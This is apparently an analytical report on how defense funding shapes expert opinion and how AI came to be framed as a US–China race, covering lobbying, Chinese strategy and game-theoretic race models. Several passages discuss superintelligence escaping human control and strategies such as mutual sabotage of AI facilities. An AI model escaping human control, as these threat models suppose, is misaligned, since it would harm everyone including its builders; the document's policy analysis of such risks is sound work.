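The longest-running argument about defense funding at universities concerns physics, and is mainly between the historians Paul Forman and Daniel Kevles. Forman documented how much money was involved, and Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, summarized the figures in a lecture. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for academic research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between. Those agencies include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was formally civilian but ran the nuclear-weapons complex.

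Forman concluded that this money changed the character of physics by drawing physicists away from understanding nature and toward technical feats and gadgets. The historian Stuart Leslie held a similar view. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes him as writing that the military "set the paradigm" for postwar research in many disciplines.

Kevles, by contrast, held that physicists kept control of their own intellectual program. He argues in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished and diversified under defense patronage, with particle physics growing alongside fields of direct military use, such as microelectronics. Later research on individual careers gives this view some support. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) follows Marlan Scully, a physicist in quantum optics, which Forman's side uses as a prime example. Scully and others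 worked on military devices and the foundations of physics at the same time, and each kind of work contributed to the other.

Some cases fit both accounts. In the early 1960s, a group of consultants that included Nicolaas Bloembergen and Charles Townes studied whether lasers could shoot down missiles. Their work launched nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with matter, and helped earn Bloembergen a Nobel Prize, according to AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018). The work was fundamental science, which fits Kevles's account, but a military problem had led the physicists to it, which fits Forman's. Much of the dispute is about whether "control" means choosing the problem or choosing how to solve it.

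Neither historian could observe the research that physicists did not do. Oreskes came closer in oceanography by finding proposals that the Navy had refused. In 1965 an oceanographer wanted to use Alvin, a research submarine built with Navy money, to look for giant squid. The Navy refused, and the first sighting of one in its natural habitat, by a Japanese team, did not make news until 2005. Oreskes also argues that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s, and that the Navy's priorities kept them from doing so. This is good evidence of perspective filtering, although Jouvenet notes that it comes from a small number of research centers. Navy funding also led to discoveries that the Navy had not been looking for, as when scientists later used Alvin to explore the seafloor and discovered hydrothermal vents and the animals that live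 around them.

In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe warns that historians who look only at funding miss the role of belief, since American and Soviet leaders meant much of what they said about communism and capitalism. Many oceanographers shared the Navy's anticommunism. Oreskes suspects that decades of working with the Navy strengthened it. If so, the funding changed some scientists' values as well as their topics. Shared beliefs could therefore be a cause of the funding, a result of it, or both.

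### How far to trust the nuclear evidence

Egeland and Pelopidas say their findings make a funding effect plausible but do not prove one. Nine analysts are too few to represent a profession. Earlier interviewees suggested some of the others, which can bring in people with the same grievances. The researchers chose interviewees to learn how influence works, so the near-universal admission of self-censorship is not an estimate of how common it is in the profession. Interviews can also understate influence. Oreskes found that oceanographers later played down how far military aims had guided their work, and some may have believed their own accounts.

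The study also lacks a comparison group, because nearly every think tank in it took money from donors with a stake in nuclear weapons. The donor lists were too vague to compare heavily dependent think tanks with lightly dependent ones, and Egeland and Pelopidas did not systematically compare what the think tanks published. They left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, whose contributions they believed to be tiny. Another team that added up similar donations had the same difficulty, conceding in an article for Responsible Statecraft (2021) that it did not know how the money had influenced the think tanks' work.

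Egeland and Pelopidas write in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis* that their research program refuses money from nuclear-weapons stakeholders. This frees them from the conflict of interest they describe, but it also gives them a reason to think the refusal matters.

Think tanks usually answer such criticism by pointing to their independence policies, such as CNAS's rule on editorial control. A rule like this can prevent censorship if managers enforce it. It does much less to prevent self-censorship, because scholars themselves decide what to leave out, and it does nothing for a project that never found a funder.

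The interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought it increased their freedom. Another complained that donors with conflicting interests had forced them to water down their arguments until nothing controversial was left. Both could be right about their own institutions. Having many donors protects an analyst from pressure by any one of them, but not from a view they all share. One interviewee said every funder on their topic held broadly the same view. The length of a funder's commitment may matter as much as the number of donors. An analyst at a think tank with close ties to one main funder felt fairly secure because that funder could not easily withdraw.

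### From nuclear weapons to AI

Some of this should apply to AI, since some of the institutions are the same. RAND, CSIS and Brookings were all in the nuclear sample and work on AI policy. Their analysts also depend on funders who can decline to renew a grant or contract. Some of the same arms makers appear on the donor lists.

The pressure on particular opinions may differ between nuclear policy and AI. A nuclear analyst who questions deterrence is attacking the policy or product of most large funders in the field. Warning about misalignment doesn't put an AI analyst in the same position, because armed forces also want systems that do what their users intend. A closer parallel would be an analyst who wants strict limits on military AI, or a treaty with China to slow development. If security funding causes self-censorship about AI, it is more likely to be on those subjects. Misalignment and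 domestic harms are more exposed to filtering, since a defense agency can leave them to others.

Nuclear policy and AI also differ in how much other funding is available. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw too little measurable progress, according to the Wilson Center. In AI, Coefficient Giving funds work on catastrophic risks, including at some institutions that also take defense money. In the invented example, a second group of funders with equally large budgets and opposite preferences would cancel the tilt. Real funders are unlikely to balance so exactly, but an analyst worried about misalignment who loses a defense grant has a better chance of finding another funder than a critic of nuclear deterrence does.

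Governments control most of the secret information about nuclear weapons, while private companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems. An AI expert may need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, much as a nuclear expert needs a security clearance. Needing that permission gives the expert a reason not to offend the company, even if no defense agency pays for the work.

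## How AI came to be described as a race with China

American officials described AI as a contest between great powers before China had a national plan to lead in it. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford University to ask technology companies for help, and announced a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley to do business with them. His deputy, Robert Work, had developed a strategy to use AI and automation to offset Chinese and Russian advances, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. In the fall of 2016 Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

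China's State Council followed in 2017 with a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history from a news site on AI policy, treats this plan as the start of American fears of losing. Given what Carter and Cruz had already said, the plan probably strengthened those fears more than it started them. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and the think tank CSIS then described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. The article is an early case of a contractor and a think tank openly promoting the framing together, though it doesn't show that money changed any analyst's opinion.

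Companies were also making the argument in private. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided the story was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

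### The commission and the Action Plan

Congress gave the framing official standing by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its 2021 final report, the commission predicted that the United States would probably lose its AI lead to China within a decade unless it acted. The commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

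Several commissioners came from companies that could benefit. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes a description of the commission as "helmed by" technology executives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that critics objected to Schmidt investing in AI start-ups through a venture capital firm while urging the military to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon's request for AI funding then more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This was well short of the fivefold increase, and some of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

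The commission also warned that the concentration of AI in a few large technology companies threatened American competitiveness, because start-ups could not afford the computing power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, notes that later proposals largely dropped this concern. One of the groups behind those proposals was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt set up with private money when the commission closed.

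By 2025, the race had become the government's stated reason for its AI policy. That year's AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The Biden administration had used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while the Trump administration used it to justify removing regulations and selling American technology as widely as possible.

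Members of Congress have also invoked the race to support different arguments. Roll Call reports that in January 2026, Representative Andy Barr used it to argue for more coal power, and Representative Gregory Meeks used it to criticize Trump for allowing some chip sales to China. Officials also disagree about who is ahead. Barr said the United States was on the verge of losing, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, said China was "trailing substantially".

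Despite this framing, in spring 2026 the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. Around the same time, Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. So an official who wants America to win may still be willing to negotiate with China.

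### Who promoted the framing, and what they stood to gain

Defense agencies wanted money for new technology and help from engineers who often preferred civilian work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video and images, and Google let its contract lapse. The next year Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, urged technology companies to work with the military and pointed to China's ambitions.

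Established contractors had mixed interests, because fear of China supports larger defense budgets, but newer companies have used it to attack how the Pentagon buys from older ones. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, argued in a 2024 essay that mergers had ruined the defense industry and that the threat from China required faster buying and fewer rules. Booz Allen is the only long-established contractor that Transformer names as a promoter of the race.

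Palantir and Scale AI, a newer supplier, had a more direct interest, since they sell AI to the military. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts the Defense Department's actual payments to Palantir since 2008 at $1.4 billion or more. It also found that nine AI companies with Pentagon business, or large stakes in such companies, had increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

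Companies facing regulation cited China as a reason not to regulate them. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a news photographer captured, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Former senior security officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all 12 signatories had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

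That letter resembles what critics of security funding describe, because people with security credentials lent their authority to the race argument. Several of the companies also sell to the military. But the companies wanted to defeat antitrust bills, and nothing in the episode suggests that Pentagon money was involved. The ties could also reflect selection rather than influence.

AI developers made similar arguments when the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Google asked for a federal law overriding state rules on the most advanced models. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about "American-Led, Democratic AI", according to a footnote in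 Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee.

Meta has paid for advertising through an advocacy group, the American Edge Project. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, puts Meta's spending on the group at more than $85 million and says the group's ads called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In 2026 the group's chief executive wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans "into handcuffing ourselves", according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026). The same article cites WIRED's finding that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Such videos may reach people who would ignore a company's own ads, and viewers may not know who paid for them.

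Investors can profit from both less regulation and more military spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is investing more than $1 billion in defense technology. It also funded a website that told Californians a 2024 AI safety bill would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in chips, energy and data centers. The fund gives him a financial interest, but it doesn't show that this interest motivated the essay, since someone who believed the essay might have made the same investments.

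Companies that promote the race can also want opposite policies that suit their own businesses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead of China's government because it could use powerful AI for repression. Anthropic published the paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026). The company favors tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which makes them, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

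The China argument hasn't always worked. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but did not enact it, although supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden rejected the claim that the country needed domestic monopolies to counter foreign ones.

### Is China racing?

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a US–China race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer history, are working on a longer study of the subject. Their case rests mainly on what China's government has published and done. Its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of its AI strategy, concerns the use of AI across industries and never mentions AGI. The current five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The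 government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state program to build AGI would probably need.

Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But this is weak evidence about what Chinese companies want, because a lack of money and American limits on chip sales hold them back.

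The AI Now Institute makes a different argument, about how China is invoked in domestic debates. American companies claimed that regulation would handicap them against unregulated Chinese rivals, while China was passing data-protection laws and taking antitrust action against its own largest technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent. This undermines a common lobbying claim, but a government can regulate its companies and still compete hard with another country.

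Those who think the race is real can quote Chinese leaders. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily, a state newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. China also relaxed its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, dropping a requirement for licenses before release but keeping strict content controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats this as a Chinese version of the American habit of giving up regulation for speed, which would mean the race is not purely an American construction.

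Some Chinese companies have also said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that the head of Alibaba called it the company's main objective. Executives at DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have voiced the same ambition. These are the aims of a few companies rather than a government plan, but American worries about an AGI race are partly about companies too. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Several prominent ones think it will need a body to learn about the physical world, which would make it a different project from the larger language models that American companies are building.

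Military use is a separate reason for concern. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could greatly change how countries fight, and urged states not to seek military dominance through it. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes a claim that Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. Procurement records would be better evidence than either statement, because they show what an army is buying. But large Chinese orders for AI-guided drones would show an arms competition, which can exist without a race to AGI.

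The performance gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed by some measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that it fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, and AEI quotes a 2026 Stanford University study as finding that China appeared to have "nearly erased any US lead". But Brookings sees a clear American lead across many tests, including long tasks that models carry out on their own. Both findings can be right, because two models with nearly equal scores on one test may differ widely on harder work. Even a small gap, which shows that Chinese developers are capable, is not evidence of what their government intends.

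Much of the dispute is therefore about facts that researchers can check, such as test scores, budgets and published plans. The evidence supports the view that China is making a serious effort to lead in AI and to use it widely, but it does not show a government program to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes only that China is not obviously behaving "in public" as if it wants to be first to superintelligence, and public behavior cannot rule out a secret program.

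Other parts of the dispute are about definitions or forecasts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that China was running several races at once, in areas such as robotics and the everyday use of AI. He still recommended export controls, which promoters of the single-race idea also want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a security think tank, traces the competition to American and Chinese differences over world order, which would exist without AI. Whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead can only be forecast. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent.

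### How often the framing appears

*Mainframes*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, made the first large count of articles describing AI as a competition. It searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The number using this framing grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before China's AI plan. The Americans who most often used the framing to call for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. The count included rivalry between companies and between countries other than China, so it overstates talk of a US–China race.

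In a later brief, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI. The most common was competition, which presents AI as a race. In 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three framings combined, which were killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four, often because they were plain business news.

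Newer studies don't continue this series. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. One of the four dominant frames combined the images of a journey and a race. Stone's result looks very different from CSET's 95 percent, probably because people arguing about policy use more figurative language than reporters covering a company's earnings.

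*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to identify the lesson of each of 12,924 news articles published since 2022. North American articles drew cautionary lessons more often than those from China, India or the Middle East, mostly because North American news is more negative in general. The study did not count how often articles used the race framing, and its cautionary lessons could include warnings about losing to China as well as warnings about unsafe chatbots. It is therefore unclear how the framing's share of coverage has changed since 2020. Politicians have noticed how common the framing is, and at a hearing in January 2026, Representative Blake Moore worried that talk of a race was losing its force.

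### Company lobbying or funded experts

Company lobbying has left much more evidence than security-funded experts have, including advertisements, submissions to the government and campaigns against particular bills. The companies and their allies also had many chances to speak to lawmakers directly. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz has said that policymakers become less interested in regulation once the conversation turns to China. As an investor, he may exaggerate this effect, but companies probably wouldn't keep paying to spread the message if they thought it was useless.

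The most direct evidence of a role for security-funded experts is the Booz Allen article with CSIS. CSET found that articles using any of its four frames mentioned political leaders and technology executives more often than academics, authors or computer scientists. That suggests a smaller role for experts, but it may also reflect reporters' preference for famous names. Experts could have mattered more earlier. CSET found that talk of competition hardened in foreign-policy outlets between 2012 and 2015 and later spread to general outlets, and suggested that the earlier coverage may have encouraged the later coverage. Think-tank analysts write for foreign-policy outlets, but so do officials and journalists, and CSET's counts do not record who paid the writers.

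Neither explanation fully accounts for the framing. Carter, Work and Cruz were presenting AI as a race with China before Facebook used that argument against regulation in 2018, so company lobbying against regulation cannot have started the framing. China's 2017 plan would have alarmed some Americans even if nobody had money at stake. A review of the literature on an "AI cold war" by He and Heeks finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the narrative by treating AI as a matter of national security. Critics in that literature say the narrative also serves technology companies and defense contractors.

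Nobody has measured how much each group contributed to the framing of AI as a race with China, but the evidence supports a rough ranking. Defense officials and politicians did most to establish the framing, and companies and investors did most to turn it into an argument against regulation. Security-funded experts may have made the framing more respectable, but their documented role is small. If defense agencies and arms makers stopped funding think tanks, most of the people now promoting the framing would still have the same reasons to do so.

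## Whether the arguments alone would put rival states first

Experts may rank China's AI above every other AI danger because they find the arguments convincing. If the arguments are good, they explain the ranking without any need to cite defense funding. Even if they are weak, funding might not be the cause, because people believe weak arguments for many other reasons. Either way, it helps to know which assumptions the ranking depends on.

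### The case for winning

The case for putting rival states first has four premises:

- Advanced AI could give the first country to build it a lasting military advantage.
- An authoritarian rival would use that advantage to coerce others.
- If one country holds back, nothing makes the other do the same.
- A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down for safety.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, is the best-known statement of the military premise. Its main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated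 scientists might produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the state that fell behind, if new sensors and tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers.

The lead might also grow by itself. Amadori and colleagues explain that once AI does most AI research, the country with the better AI improves faster and its rivals fall further behind. They call this view the "dominance doctrine".

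Both claims have critics. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies could also wipe out a lead. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects China to steal the key American algorithms unless AI companies tighten their security very soon. Even very tight security may not be enough, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, according to a study by Toby Ord summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The military premise therefore holds only if the lead is both large and hard to steal.

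On coercion, Aschenbrenner points out that past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might rebel. Robots programmed to obey would remove that check. Anthropic uses a similar argument in its paper on the competition with China. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and relies on their record of mass surveillance and their treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic was more certain, and told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence" with the United States (Chhabra, 2025). China's published plans don't settle what its leaders intend, but the premise doesn't depend on proof of a plan for conquest, because it would be reckless to let a repressive government gain overwhelming power on the assumption that it would never use it.

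Aschenbrenner's argument about restraint rests on a comparison with Cold War arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could win that lead by cheating, and each side would fear that the other was about to try.

This premise is probably the hardest to dismiss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, accepts that monitoring a ban would be difficult and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. But some cooperation needs no enforcement, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. A country that learns how to control one therefore has a reason to share the method. During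 the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder when the technology is complex, because explaining it can expose other secrets.

The safety premise matters most for experts who also fear misalignment, since it gives them a reason to want to win the race. Aschenbrenner writes that a country with a two-year lead could use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point to check its systems. A country only two months ahead would have no such margin. In his account, once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for limits on dangerous AI.

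Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar under the name "entente". *The Hopium Wars*, by Max Tegmark, quotes a passage in which Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", partly by securing its supply chain. Amodei hoped the coalition could turn this lead into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. Anthropic's statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit raised the need for democratic leadership in AI first, and the dangers of misuse and of autonomous AI second. The order may only reflect a choice of presentation, but it matches the logic of the entente, in which the lead comes first and gives the coalition room to work on safety.

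### The case against racing

Critics of racing say the plan could fail at several points even if its premises are true. A government that gains a lead may not use it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The lead may also be small. Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project that leaks would keep rivals close behind, and so rejected plans that leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

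China might also attack before it lost the race. States have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, and the introduction to *Situational Awareness* describes an all-out race as the lucky outcome and an all-out war as the unlucky one. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over it. But they think the danger would rise if one side could see the other's AI improving explosively.

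The deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China also has a poor precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union refused, seeing it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to research by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that Hatz reviews. The later nuclear nonproliferation treaty succeeded only after each superpower could destroy the other. Aschenbrenner cites nonproliferation as the one approach shown to work, but on this reading it worked because neither side was dominant.

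Preparing to win may also make the rival race, as Rendall and colleagues warn. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection and draws on the scholar Nathan Sears. Sears argued that the world failed to remove plausible existential threats in the twentieth century because leaders treated them as matters of national defense instead of dangers to humanity. The objection is strongest if China's leaders have not yet decided whether to race.

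The most basic objection is that a misaligned superintelligence would harm the winner of the race too. Tegmark writes that if the United States fights China in a race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". According to Amadori and colleagues, people who fear dominance and people who fear extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence could control it.

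Aschenbrenner calls himself "incredibly bullish" about solving the technical problem of controlling AI, and thinks the methods already planned will probably work for systems somewhat smarter than people. He is much more worried about the rapid jump to vastly smarter systems, and says the world is "counting way too much on luck". Someone who accepted everything he says about China but thought control was unlikely would have little reason to want either country to win.

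### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to finish first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

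Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

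Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by going just below 0.5. Winning would then be worth about 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower takes the risk. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower has to go below 0.3 to win. Winning and losing are then both worth about 0.3 to the follower, so it no longer gains by lowering its safety level. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

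In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the following chances of disaster:

| Size of the lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

Both sides of the argument can use this table. A bigger lead makes the race safer, as Aschenbrenner claims, but halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. Trying to pull ahead can increase the risk if it makes the teams more hostile. If a campaign to win raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 55 percent.

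More competitors usually make disaster more likely. If *µ* and enmity are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A larger *µ* makes the race safer, because skill counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

With two teams and the same settings, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Good intelligence about China's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

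The percentages illustrate how these factors interact and are not estimates of the real danger. The model leaves out war and assumes that all teams are equally hostile and that safety measures slow teams down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes this last assumption, arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. If that is right, a country could have stricter rules without falling behind. Hatz describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous. In that model, safety research can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

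### Trying to guard against both dangers

Some strategies treat losing control of AI and a rival's victory as equally serious. The most prominent is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt and Wang both had a financial interest in military technology. If financial interest alone determined what people feared, the two would be unlikely to warn that AI might escape control.

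Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes. They compare a country that had superintelligence when no other did to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that attitude corresponds to an enmity of about 1.

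Hatz describes the strategy's three parts. First, the United States would use AI to become more competitive. Second, it would keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors by controlling chips and protecting the files that contain trained models. The third part is deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each major power could sabotage the others' most important AI facilities, and that threat would discourage any of them from rushing to gain dominance. An American attempt at dominance would be as likely to provoke an attack as a Chinese one.

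Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and find it hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centers over work that looks harmless. They cite an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney whose title says that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Deterrence also requires each side to know how advanced the other's AI is, which is much harder than counting missiles. A country that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too early or too late.

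Rendall and colleagues also worry about both loss of control and a rival's victory, but they recommend avoiding the race. They favor safety research by countries, together where possible and alone where necessary, and would bring Chinese experts into international discussions on AI safety. These measures would help whoever built superintelligence first, but would offer less protection if China developed a controllable system and used it to dominate others, the outcome Aschenbrenner fears most.

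Amodei's views have also become more mixed. Ryan (2026) reports in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that Amodei, in a June 2026 essay, proposed outside testing of the most powerful models and said governments should be able to block dangerous ones. Loss of control is one of the four grounds for blocking a model.

### Where domestic harms go

Job losses, discrimination and concentrated corporate power hardly appear in the strategic arguments. Aschenbrenner's chapter on competition with China treats the full automation of labor as a source of national strength, because it could let the leading economy grow by tens of percent a year and build weapons in huge numbers. The chapter doesn't cover what happens to the workers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's AI either succeeds or causes a disaster, so a system that worked perfectly and put millions out of work would count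 as a success.

Amadori and colleagues place unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation in what they call the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many tasks without overturning the world order. Someone who expects conquest or extinction within a few years may reasonably give those problems lower priority, because extinction, unlike job loss, would leave nobody for a government to compensate.

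But that reasoning depends on a forecast, and people who doubt the forecast have no reason to accept the ranking. Many domestic harms are already happening, while superintelligence is still a prediction. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise that AGI is coming soon is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society. An official who believes that AGI will soon transform everything may see little point in a rule about how algorithms screen job applicants.

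Irreversibility is also a poor reason to leave out the risk of concentrated power at home. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be removed, because robotic soldiers don't rebel. The same technology could make a dictator in the United States just as hard to remove, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators". Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem. He doesn't want "random CEOs" to control such a weapon, so he wants the US government to take charge, with the country's institutions as the safeguard. That may be a reasonable bet, but anyone who argues for winning the race needs to defend it, because an American victory wouldn't protect freedom if it led to dictatorship at home.

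In a January 2026 essay, Amodei said democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder reports that critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency track migrants. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would let governments block models over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three, but not over discrimination or job loss.

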